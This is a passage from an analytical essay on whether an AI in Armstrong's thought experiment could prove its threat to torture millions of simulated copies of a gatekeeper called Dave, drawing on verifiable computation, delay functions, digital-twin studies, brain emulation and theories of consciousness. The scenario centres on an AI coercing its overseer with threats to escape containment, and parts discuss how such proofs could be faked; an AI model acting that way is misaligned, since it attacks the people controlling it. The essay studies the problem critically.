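A copy also learns nothing from the proof about the program's content or about what will happen to him. The fingerprint on his screen might belong to a different program from the one simulating him. The threatener may also have invented any accompanying evidence that it will torture the copies, or that it will spare them once he gives in. A chip's signature, a contract or a phone call from a trusted colleague would be no more reliable.

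### Why a random number does not help

Dave can't find out whether he is the original or a copy by drawing a random number. Suppose he tosses a coin 128 times and writes down the result. If he is the original, the threatener couldn't have predicted it. But every copy also tosses a coin and gets a result that looks just as random to him.

Suppose there are N copies, and Dave's credence that he is the original is 1/(N + 1) before he starts. Any particular sequence of tosses has a probability of 1/2¹²⁸ if he is the original. If the copies draw their numbers in the same way, it has the same probability if he is a copy. By Bayes' theorem, his credence afterwards is

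(1/(N + 1) × 1/2¹²⁸) / (1/(N + 1) × 1/2¹²⁸ + N/(N + 1) × 1/2¹²⁸) = 1/(N + 1).

Elga's principle fixed Dave's credence before the draw, and the draw gives him no reason to change it, because nobody has told him which number belongs to the original. Dave therefore no longer needs the principle, even though it stops applying once the original and the copies have different numbers in front of them and their states no longer match.

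The calculation depends on the copies drawing their numbers the same way the original does. If a careless threatener gave its copies only even numbers, an odd number would prove to Dave that he was the original. With one copy, an even number would lower his credence that he was the original from one half to one third. Any decent random number generator avoids this mistake. The threatener could also pause the simulation until the original sends his number as a challenge, and then make every copy's coin land the same way as his. The copies wouldn't notice the wait, and they would all see the original's number.

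## Whether an accepted proof shows that copies exist now, and how many

Suppose Dave has accepted a proof, and the program in it really is a model of him. He then knows that somebody has a record of a simulated Dave. But the threat is about several million copies that exist now, and a record of one run is weak evidence that they exist.

### Having a record and running a program

*Trustworthy Distributed Certification of Program Execution* (2024) contrasts verifiable computing, which proves a result, with the harder task of verifying that somebody executed a program. In one example, a customer pays for software tests but can't check whether the tester ran them on the right version, or ran them at all.

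A result can be correct even if nobody went through the steps. Take a program that starts at 5 and adds 3 a trillion times, modulo 97. It ends at 58, which anyone can work out with one multiplication and one addition. If a proof covers only the output, a threatener that finds such a shortcut can skip the steps and still be proving a true statement. For a simulated Dave, the threatener would have to work out the last words he typed without computing what he went through before typing them.

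A proof of knowledge of the whole trace comes much closer to showing that a simulation took place. The prover must have every state from s(0) to s(T), including those in which the copy only sits and thinks. As Song puts it, even this statement is "not about which GPU executed what".

A complete trace need not come from an ordinary run either. In the adding program, the state after i steps is 5 + 3i, so a prover could fill in the states in any order. Similarly, a company can write an answer with a small language model and then run the finished text through a large one, which processes known text in parallel. Song accepts this as legitimate if every word satisfies the large model's sampling rule. For a brain, nobody knows a formula for the later states or a way to guess them with little computation, so the only practical way to fill in the trace is to compute the steps in order.

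Once the trace exists, anyone who has it can make a proof from it. A comment on the forum post *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* describes a hypothetical log of every change in a brain's neurons, and a second brain whose neurons ignore their inputs and follow the log. It is hard to say whether the second brain would feel anything, but a proof made from the log would be just as valid as one made during the original run.

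### Old proofs and fresh numbers

A proof is a file that stays valid after the simulation ends. The threatener could have simulated Dave once last year, deleted everything except the proof, and resent it whenever it wanted something from him.

Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, analyse this problem for proofs of long computations. If the input depends only on a message the prover chose, the prover can do the work at any time and present the result as new. A timestamp on the finished proof records only when the prover published it, so it can't show when the work began. The input must therefore include something nobody could have known earlier. Song uses a random number of at least 128 bits from the client. Without it, a company could resend an old answer with its old proof.

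Dave's random number also has to affect the simulation. Suppose the program stores the number in a spare register and never uses it. The threatener could take last year's trace, write the new number into that register on every later line, and make a new proof. All the equations would hold, although nobody had simulated anything since last year.

Because the program is secret, Dave can't see where his number goes. To rule out this trick, he would have to know that the copy perceives the number, for example on the simulated screen. A copy who reads a different number has different brain states from then on, and there is no known way to get those from an old trace. Even then, the number shows only that the part of the run after it is recent. If it enters in the last second, everything before that may be a year old.

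The run may also be over by the time Dave sees the proof, which could take 21 hours to make. With enough machines, the threatener could prove the run in stretches of a few seconds, each with a new number from Dave, and the proofs would lag only slightly behind the run. But neither these proofs nor a chip's attestation shows that the program is still running a second later.

### A proof shown to a copy

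If Dave is a copy, the proof on his screen might be about his own run. Such a proof can't cover the moment he sees it.

If the proof appears on the skeptic's screen at step k, his state contains the proof from then on. To make a proof that also covered step k, the threatener would need the fingerprint of a trace that already contains the finished proof. It could guess the proof, run the simulation with the guess on the screen, and hope that the proof of that run matches. But a proof contains at least one 256-bit fingerprint, so this would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. In practice, a genuine proof can therefore cover only the steps up to k − 1.

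Song had to avoid the same circularity in FlashProve-Next. In a long conversation, the system issues a commitment to each turn so that the next turn can refer back to it, and the company's reply includes that commitment. The commitment covers the answer but not the fields the proof system adds, because otherwise it would have to cover itself.

The copy decides after seeing the proof, so the proof never covers his decision or anything that happens to him afterwards. In practice, it also leaves out the time spent waiting for the proof. If the original waits 21 hours for a proof that covers five minutes of simulation, a copy must also live through 21 hours of waiting to match him. A second proof could cover that wait, but it would take even longer to make, and the copy would have to live through that time as well.

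The threatener could show Dave a proof of what someone decided, such as a copy who saw an earlier proof yesterday and refused. Dave can learn from the new proof what that copy did, but he can't be that copy at the moment of that decision, because the copy was looking at a different proof.

### Measuring elapsed time by computation

Dave's random number shows that the later part of the run began after he sent it, but not how long the run lasted. The threatener could have finished within a few seconds and deleted everything.

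Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan (2013), in *Publicly verifiable proofs of sequential work*, found puzzles whose solutions show that time has passed. Solving one takes N hash function evaluations in sequence, but checking the solution is quick. Extra processors don't help, because each evaluation needs the result of the one before. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, define a related function with only one valid output for each input. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova timed such a function on an Apple M4 computer, where a million steps took 7 seconds and checking them took 12 milliseconds.

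The threatener could build a delay function into the simulation. After each simulated second, the program would hash the copy's state, run the hash through the delay function and show the output to the copy. If Dave sends his number at noon and the delays add up to at least five minutes, the threatener can't have begun the last simulated second much before 12:05. Dave could get much the same assurance by sending a new number every few seconds, so the delay function mainly saves him the trouble.

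Its weakness is that it counts steps, not seconds. *PoSME* (2026) calls it a common misconception that sequential work proves how much clock time has passed, since special hardware can carry out the steps faster. According to Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, a delay of T steps shows only that at least T/ρ seconds have passed, where ρ is the most steps per second the prover could manage. Somebody has to estimate ρ from what hardware can do, because cryptography doesn't supply it.

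Their M4 ran about 142,000 steps per second, so filling five minutes would take it about 43 million steps. A machine ten times as fast would finish them in 30 seconds. Boneh and colleagues warn that a tenfold speedup would be a serious problem for anyone using delay functions as timestamps. The design in *PoSME* makes the speed of the steps depend on how fast memory responds, which limits the estimated advantage of special chips to about 1.3 times. That estimate assumes hardware that people know how to build, and a superhuman threatener may have better hardware.

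A delay function also doesn't show who did the work. As Yesmukhanov and Tlessova point out, the prover may have passed the challenge on to someone else. If a third party runs the simulation of Dave, the threatener may have no power over the copy it threatens to torture.

### Identical runs have identical traces

A toy program illustrates why the number of copies is hard to prove. At each step, the program squares its state and adds an input a, modulo 97. Six copies start at 3 and run for four steps.

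| Copy | Input a | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3, 10, 4, 17, 96 |
| B | 1 | 3, 10, 4, 17, 96 |
| C | 1 | 3, 10, 4, 17, 96 |
| D | 1 | 3, 10, 4, 17, 96 |
| E | 2 | 3, 11, 26, 96, 3 |
| F | 3 | 3, 12, 50, 78, 73 |

For A, B and C, the threatener has to compute only one trace. It can send the same proof three times, or mask the trace with new random values each time so that the proofs look unrelated. The statements these proofs establish are true whether the program ran once or a million times. For D, E and F, by contrast, accepted proofs for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 show that somebody computed three traces.

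The same goes for three simulated Daves in identical rooms and three who see a red, a green and a blue lamp. But if the lamps come on after four minutes, the threatener may have run the first four minutes once, saved the state, and continued it three times. The differences also have to affect the person, because a threatener could turn one run into a million different traces by writing a different serial number into a spare register of each.

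Copies can be different enough to count, and Dave could still be one of them, if what differs gives him no clue to who he is. Suppose each copy tosses a coin 128 times. Their traces will almost certainly all differ from then on, but Dave, who has tossed a coin too, still can't tell whether he is the original. If he knew that the program worked this way, a million proofs could show him a million separate runs from the tosses onwards.

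Making a proof can itself add runs of the simulation. Instead of storing most intermediate values, Solberg's prover recomputes them three times, once to commit to them, once to prove the equations, and once to answer the verifier's queries. An earlier version made two more passes over every layer. With a similar prover, the threatener would run a copy through the same five minutes three times for a single proof, and Dave would have caused the repetitions by asking for it.

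### Attempts to count runs

Some blockchain networks pay several people to check the same computation, and their designers want to stop the checkers from copying one another's results. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, describe proving that you have checked a computation as an open problem. They adopted an idea from Justin Drake's forum post *Proof of independent execution*, in which each participant hashes every piece of the computation's trace together with a personal secret. Each participant's hashes are then different, so nobody can submit someone else's.

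A reader of the post asked why participants couldn't do the computation once and combine it with different secrets. The reply was that they could, because a single run can feed many hashes as it goes. Koch and Reitwießner add a financial penalty. Anyone who learns another participant's secret before the deadline can reveal it and collect half of that participant's deposit. This may deter strangers from working together, but a threatener that runs all the copies itself has no partner who could betray it.

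Attested hardware does better, because each report identifies a particular processor. If three million copies each had their own processor, the threatener could send Dave three million reports, each containing his random number. A bluffer would need the signing key of every processor. The WireTap attack took about 45 minutes to extract one key, so extracting three million at that rate would take one person more than 250 years.

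Dave could also try to measure how much hardware the threatener has. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a GPU a batch of fresh puzzles and time the answers. The method is meant to work even when nobody can trust the machine or its owner, but they describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. Quick answers to enough puzzles would suggest that the threatener owns or rents enough computing power for three million simulations. The answers wouldn't show Dave what the GPUs do when they aren't solving his puzzles.

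### Proofs of replication

Storage companies pose a similar problem. A customer may pay for three copies of a file, while the company keeps only one and uses it to answer every check. *Proof of Replication* (Benet, Dalrymple and Greco, 2017) proposes a way to detect this. The company encodes each copy with a different key, using a deliberately slow, reversible procedure, so the encoded copies all differ and nobody can quickly derive one from another.

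The verifier then asks for random pieces and times the answers. An honest company reads the pieces from its disks, but a company that kept only the original file has to redo the encoding, which Benet and colleagues suggest should take 10 or 100 times as long as an honest answer. Boneh and colleagues describe a version in which the encoding uses a delay function. If the company has stored only 90% of the encoded blocks, each request has a 10% chance of catching it, so after 50 requests its chance of escaping is about 0.5%.

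This method doesn't carry over to identical runs. It can count copies of a file only because it first makes them different, which does the customer no harm because each one decodes to the same file. A threatener could run a simulation once, encode its trace with a million keys, and pass every test. It could also prove that it stores a million encoded copies of Dave's starting state, but nothing happens to Dave in a stored state that is never run.

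The nearest equivalent for runs would be to perform each one on data encrypted under a different key, so that each is a different computation. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data. A reader of Drake's post suggested using it this way but warned that it might be very slow. In 2018 Koch and Reitwießner considered a similar method and judged it not yet practical.

### Whether identical runs are several people

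Even if Dave knew that a million identical runs had taken place, he might doubt that they contained a million victims. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). He leaves aside whether two experiences would belong to two persons.

Bostrom argues for Duplication. Under Unification, there would seem to be no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain, since the copy would add no pain. If the universe is infinite, which he thought quite likely, every possible brain state arises somewhere by chance, and under Unification nobody could cause any pain.

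Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation in such a universe. Some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin even if it is really 2.7. A measurement of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get that result if it is true. If identical experiences count only once, the two results are equally common, and measuring 2.7 is no longer evidence that the temperature is 2.7.

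Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with identical sensory inputs. Surgeons swap small matching parts between them until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, there is no point at which you move to the other end, yet you finish there, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that the case is consistent with Duplication, because there are two streams of experience throughout, and it makes no difference whether we say the brains moved or exchanged their matter.

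Bostrom's arguments give good reason to reject Unification, because a defender would have much to explain away, but they do not refute it. Whether it is true matters a great deal to the threat. Under Unification, a million identical tortured copies have one experience of torture among them, and repeating a run to make a proof does no extra harm. Dave's credence of 1/(N + 1) that he is the original also loses its basis, because there is only one stream of experience as long as the N copies and the original match.

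The number of copies does not always equal the number of machines. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a mind on copper wires. Someone splits every component lengthwise and puts insulation between the halves, making two computers. He argues that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, even though no current was crossing between the halves before, because each half would now respond separately if it received a different input. Doubling each small component and rejoining the signals after it does not create a second experience, because the two halves still can't act independently. In some intermediate cases, according to Bostrom, the number of experiences is fractional.

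An execution trace records what a computer did, but not what it would have done with different inputs. If Bostrom is right that the number of minds depends on what would have happened with different inputs, even complete traces of both computers don't show how many minds there were. A threatener can avoid this dispute by giving every copy a slightly different life. The copies then count as separate minds whether or not Bostrom is right, and the threatener can prove how many there are, though it needs a separate proof for each one.

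## Whether the program is a faithful model of the skeptic

Even a perfect count of the runs would mean little to Dave if the program did not model him. The threatener can name the program "Dave", but the proof covers only the program's fingerprint.

### No formal definition of a person

To prove that the program is a model of Dave, the threatener would have to define "a model of Dave" in the statement being proved, in a form that a proof system can turn into equations. Nobody has such a definition for Dave or anyone else. This is the specification problem, and faster provers and better verifiers don't help with it because it concerns what to prove.

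The question is difficult partly because people mean different things by "the same person". Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates three questions about AI imitations of people: whether the system behaves like this particular person, whether it could pass for some human being, and whether it is an individual with something of its own to lose. A chatbot playing a fictional character may pass for human without resembling any real person. The threatener needs a program that behaves like the skeptic in particular.

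Brunet measures likeness by how well a judge can tell the imitation from the original. If the judge is right in a fraction *a* of trials, the likeness is 1 − |2*a* − 1|. It is 1 when the judge does no better than a coin toss, and 0.2 when the judge is right nine times out of ten. A program that fools a stranger may not fool a spouse, so the score depends on the judge and how long they may ask questions as well as on the program, whereas the threatener's proof is about the program alone.

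The threatener could instead define the model by its origin. It would convert a scan of Dave's brain into a program by a public procedure and prove that the committed program is the result. This is provable in principle because the conversion is a computation. But somebody would have to vouch that the scan was of Dave's brain, and brain scientists would have to agree that the procedure keeps everything that matters, which they currently don't. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say it is an open question whether a faithful model needs only the neurons and their connections or also hormones, non-neuronal cells and the states of individual molecules. They add that the field has no standard criteria for judging such models.

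### Hiding the model or revealing it

Without a definition, Dave may want to look at the program himself. While the threatener keeps it secret, he has only the word of someone who wants him to believe it. If the threatener reveals the program and its data, Dave can run it, ask it about things that only he knows, and show it to his colleagues. Every mistake they find is a reason to refuse. Even a good model would leave room for dispute, because nobody can say how many mistakes are too many.

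Compromises would help the threatener only a little. It could publish the simulator (the code that updates the neurons) and hide only the data about Dave. The proof would then show that a brain simulator ran on some committed data. That rules out a program that idles, but the data could describe a stranger's brain or a dead one. Or the threatener could let an expert whom Dave trusts examine everything in confidence. The expert could expose an obvious fake, but would have no agreed standard for approving a model that looked genuine.

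### The commit-and-predict test

Dave can also test a hidden model by its answers. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes a forerunner of this test, the Prediction Game of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Someone puts questions to a person and to a computer model of that person's brain, and tries to work out which of them is the human. Aaronson wanted a concrete definition of free will. Dave only wants to know whether the threatener can predict him, and with commitments he can find out without seeing the model:

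1. The threatener sends Dave the fingerprints of its program and of the model's starting state. After this it can't switch to a program with the right answers written into it.
2. Dave makes up 20 yes/no questions and sends them without his answers.
3. The threatener runs the program on the questions and sends a commitment to the 20 predicted answers. It mixes in a random string, so that Dave can't find the answers by hashing every possible set.
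4. Dave writes down his own answers.
5. The threatener opens the commitment, and Dave compares the two lists.
6. The threatener proves that the committed program, given Dave's questions, produced the predicted answers.

The commitment in step 3 prevents the threatener from choosing its predictions after seeing what Dave writes, and prevents Dave from contradicting them out of spite. Without step 6, the threatener could make the predictions itself while the program it threatened to torture did nothing.

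If a guesser without a model of Dave has an independent 50% chance of getting each question right, the probability of getting all 20 right is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose a good model never makes a mistake and the only alternative is guessing. If Dave starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the threatener has a good model, a perfect score raises his credence to about 99.9%.

A perfect score is much weaker evidence if outsiders can guess Dave's answers. A predictor that is right 90% of the time on each question gets all 20 right in about one attempt in eight. At 75%, it succeeds about once in 315 attempts. Dave therefore needs questions that general knowledge of people doesn't help answer. He should also consider how many others the threatener has approached. If it sends pure guesses to a million people, about one of them will see a perfect score, and that person may never hear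 about the rest.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence that the program is faithful if Dave is a copy, because the threatener can let him answer, rewind him and then send his answers as its "prediction". A copy could therefore see a perfect score even if it were a very poor likeness of the original Dave.

### How well researchers can predict individuals

Researchers already build models of individual people, often called digital twins. Most are language models given a file about a person and instructed to answer as that person would.

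In the best-known early study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and answered the test questions again two weeks later. The study became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this figure is the accuracy of the participants' digital twins divided by the participants' agreement with their own earlier answers.

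Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, they report these figures:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, gender and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
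| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Interview and surveys, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The twins with interviews and surveys matched participants' responses about 92% as well as the participants matched their own. They did worse in five economic games with real payments, where the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions and no prompted twin predicted people's choices better than the average choice in each game did.

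The last row of the table is a problem for Dave's test because someone who repeats 79.5% of their answers will match all 20 of their earlier ones only about once in a hundred attempts. Even a faithful copy could therefore fail if Dave demands a perfect score. Brunet notes more generally that a person's own inconsistency limits any test of likeness. A copy of Dave as he was five minutes ago should do better than Dave does after two weeks, since it would share his mood and recent thoughts, but it might still not be perfect.

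A longer test with a lower pass mark avoids this. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 75, a guesser passes about once in 3.5 million attempts, while a model that agrees with Dave 80% of the time passes about nine times in ten. The choice of questions still matters, because a predictor that is right 70% of the time passes about one time in six.

Peng and colleagues obtained much weaker results with new material. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and compared their responses with those of their twins on 164 outcomes. They scored the twins by how close their answers were to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same language model with no information about the person. With only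 demographic facts, the model scored 0.746, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full twins' score. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20, and using other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not meaningfully improve the results.

Newer methods may capture more of the individual. In Park and colleagues' revised study, the answers of twins built from interviews and surveys matched the actual person's 73% of the time and those of a generic simulation, which knew nothing about the person, 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the opposite, though on different questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method for selecting a person's earlier answers that are relevant to a new question. With a small language model, the method raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 57.3% to 62.3%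 in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

Dave can make the test harder for a twin by asking about matters on which he is unusual. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built twins of people in a Dutch panel from their earlier survey answers and tested the twins on their later ones. The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on subjective questions and rare responses. A twin that gets each question right 72.8% of the time would get all 20 right about once in 570 attempts, and well-chosen questions should make that rarer.

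### A good predictor need not contain a person

A superhuman AI might pass the test by the same methods as today's twins. Park and colleagues identify two of them. Sometimes the language model finds the answer in the interview, in a reply to a different question. In other cases it infers the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school is unlikely to have a job, and so is unlikely to report having a supervisor. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Neither method simulates the participant's brain or the moment when they answered.

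In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson argues that predicting you really reliably would take a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of you. He was discussing Newcomb's problem, in which a being predicts whether you will take one box or two. You could base that choice on anything in your life, such as whether the words for some childhood memory have an odd number of letters in total. Aaronson concludes that anyone who can reliably predict this single choice must be able to predict everything else about you. He calls the problem "you-complete".

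The first commenter on Aaronson's post doubted that predicting someone requires a complete emulation. For ordinary choices the doubt is well founded, since a friend can predict what you will order in a restaurant without simulating your brain. Aaronson's argument is more persuasive for a predictor that is right no matter how you try to outwit it, but 20 correct predictions don't show that a program is that good. Dave could set a harder test by making his answers depend on private memories and a little arithmetic. Even then, a program with the memories in its files could do the arithmetic as easily as a simulated Dave. A perfect score would show that the threatener had very private information about Dave, which is alarming, but the threatener might have obtained it by spying.

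Zanichelli and colleagues would call such a program a simulation. In their terminology, a simulation matches the outputs of a brain, which is all that Dave's test checks, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Elsewhere, people often use "simulation" for both, and a threatener might benefit from the ambiguity.

Elga's argument needs the copy's state to be indistinguishable from Dave's, so even matching answers would not be enough. Dave's state includes the room he sees, the chair he feels and his memory of breakfast. A program that takes in 20 lines of text and returns 20 answers may contain no simulated room, in which case Dave, who is looking at a room, can be sure that he isn't that program.

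He could add questions about his surroundings, such as which way the handle of his mug is pointing. If the AI knows, it either has a camera in the room or created the room. If it doesn't know, its copies probably don't share his exact surroundings, and Elga's principle, strictly speaking, doesn't cover them. He still couldn't rule out being a copy, because a copy in an invented room would have no way of knowing that the real room looked different.

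### Where brain emulation stands

A whole-brain emulation would come much closer to what Elga's argument needs, though whether it would have any experiences is a separate question. Researchers have made the most progress with small animals. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), researchers published a complete connectome (wiring diagram) of the adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024. A connectome of the male's central nervous system followed in September 2026.

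A connectome shows how a nervous system is organized but not how it works. To learn more about how a fly's nervous system works, researchers connected its wiring to a digital body, linking each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons that adjust its gait showed activity similar to that seen in living flies.

The male connectome also inspired many internet videos in which virtual flies appeared to play computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a music game, made little use of visual input, and its maker said that it had trained too heavily on a single track and couldn't play others.

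The human brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece mapped in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which researchers had fully checked 104. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a budget of $100 billion for a complete human connectome, even assuming steep falls in cost. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. AI could shorten that time, and the threatener in Armstrong's story may be more advanced than any existing laboratory.

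Current methods also require researchers to remove the brain after death and cut it into extremely thin slices. Dave is alive, so the threatener cannot have mapped his brain this way. Measurements of a living brain are far coarser. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the faithfulness of a model of one living person's brain depends fundamentally on how much of that brain researchers can measure, validate and keep up to date.

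### How anyone would check an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate measure of how well a model's predictions match the biological original. A model can reproduce many features of a brain's structure and still predict it badly. They describe two ways to check. Researchers can compare the model's predicted brain activity with recordings not used to build it, or they can give the model a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the original's. They also call for tests in which researchers deliberately disturb the brain and see whether the emulation responds the same way.

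Behaviour alone can be badly misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his colleagues connected the wiring of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs and the model was biologically meaningless. The artificial network had learned to make up for the wrong brain. A threatener could similarly attach a good language model to a simulation of someone else's brain and train the combination to answer like Dave.

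Dave could make this harder by having the threatener predict his brain activity as well as his answers. He would wear a cap of electrodes while he answered, and the threatener would commit to the expected signals beforehand. A program that modeled only his opinions would probably predict the signals badly. But scalp electrodes can't pick out individual neurons, so many different models might fit the recording equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, at single-cell resolution. So even a threatener with a perfect emulation of Dave could not currently demonstrate its accuracy neuron by neuron.

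### The objection from too little data

When readers discussed Armstrong's story in 2010, several doubted that the AI could have built its copies, since it had only a text terminal. One compared working out a person from small talk to squeezing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes.

A rough calculation suggests that an interview transcript holds far less data than a brain simulation would need. The two-hour interviews in Park and colleagues' study averaged 6,491 words, or about 40 kilobytes of text. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse's brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron. At that rate, an average transcript would fill the memory for about two neurons, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion.

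Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. So the best subjects for Dave's 20 questions are memories he has never written down or told anyone. It doesn't matter whether he remembers the events correctly, because a faithful copy would share his mistakes.

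The usual reply is that the threatener may have far more than one conversation to work from. It might have years of Dave's messages, photographs, purchases and medical records, and recordings from the laboratory's cameras. Some readers in 2010 added that the AI might create the copies only after it had escaped by other means, when it could collect whatever else it needed. But then the claim that the copies exist becomes a prediction, which no proof of a past run could support.

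Much of this information already exists in company databases. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) examined whether twins could be built from data collected for other purposes. It used a long-running German household survey as a stand-in for company records, and tested twins of 500 participants on 183 withheld questions. The best closeness score was 78.8%, and the highest correlation with people's own answers was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found with different questions. More information about each person improved the twins, but with diminishing returns.

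More data doesn't always help. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the errors. The models often did badly with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are old by now, so newer ones might get more out of the same posts.

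Park and colleagues found that randomly removing 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Less than half an hour of conversation can therefore reveal much about someone's opinions, and a text terminal may be enough for a threatener that only has to answer a questionnaire as Dave would. But the remaining hour and a half added little, which suggests that more conversation of the same kind wouldn't eventually capture a whole mind. Greater intelligence can extract more from the same records, but it can't recover a memory that left no trace in them. If two possible Daves would have produced the same records, nobody can tell from those records which one is real.

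A threatener that doesn't mind being wrong could fill the gaps with invented details. If a copy made this way had experiences at all, it would remember its invented childhood as vividly as Dave remembers his own. Elga's principle doesn't cover these copies either. But if Dave learned that a million of them existed, each convinced it was the real Dave, he could hardly use his memories to rule out being one of them.

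## Whether a proof could show that the simulated person is conscious

Suppose that the threatener has an emulation that matches Dave neuron by neuron. Dave can still ask whether it feels anything. Philosophers often call a system conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that system. It is like something to be Dave with a toothache, and probably like nothing to be a stone. To show that the emulation is more like Dave than like the stone, the threatener would need an argument of this form:

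1. The program has feature F.
2. Any system with feature F is conscious.
3. Therefore the program is conscious.

If F has an exact definition, the threatener may be able to prove the first statement cryptographically. The second is a premise from a theory of consciousness, and nobody can establish it by checking a computation.

### Proving that a program has a feature

Many theories of consciousness are about how the parts of a system affect one another, which a record of a single run doesn't settle. A toy system from *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) illustrates the problem. It has two bits, x and y, and takes one input bit at each step. The new x is the old y. The new y is the old x if the input is 0, and the opposite of the old x if the input is 1. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the trace of (x, y) is (0, 0), (0,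 1), (1, 0), (0, 1).

Many other rules would give the same trace, including some under which y has no effect on x. But the threatener can go back to the second state, set y to 0, and run the same program again. The next two states are both (0, 0). Together, proofs of the two runs show that changing y changed x. Nobody could try every possible change to a simulated brain this way, but the threatener might find a mathematical proof that covers all of them. It could then prove in zero knowledge that it has such a proof, much as Blum proposed for theorems. So F can be quite a rich feature of a program.

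A proof that a computation produced certain values can't easily establish a feature of the machine that ran it. Kanai and Ma compare a machine that keeps x and y in two registers, overwriting them at every step, with a circuit that has separate parts for each step and uses each part only once. Both produce the same values of x and y, so the same proof would be valid for both. Only the first machine has a lasting component that plays the role of y and feeds back on itself. Under a theory of consciousness that requires such a component, the first machine might be conscious, but the second would not be.

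### If the right organization is enough

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the relevant organization is computational. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively accepts this view, which it calls substrate independence, and infers that a sufficiently detailed emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

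The best-known argument for functionalism is David Chalmers's fading qualia thought experiment (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that their coffee smells wonderful. If silicon can't support consciousness, their experience must either fade without their noticing or vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, and Chalmers finds both implausible.

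The philosopher Ned Block replies that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, the person's experience would change during the operation, and people don't always notice changes in their experience. Other critics doubt that the silicon parts could exist. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. This objection is weaker against an emulation, which can include simulated nitric oxide, though that would take a lot of computation.

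For a functionalist, proof that the simulation ran faithfully would come close to proving that the simulated person is conscious. Kanai and Ma state as a theorem that if consciousness depends only on a system's causal organization, and a simulation has the same organization as a brain, then the simulation is conscious if the brain is. They admit that the theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is useful because it shows that a skeptic who denies that the simulation is conscious must also deny either that organization is what matters or that the simulation has it.

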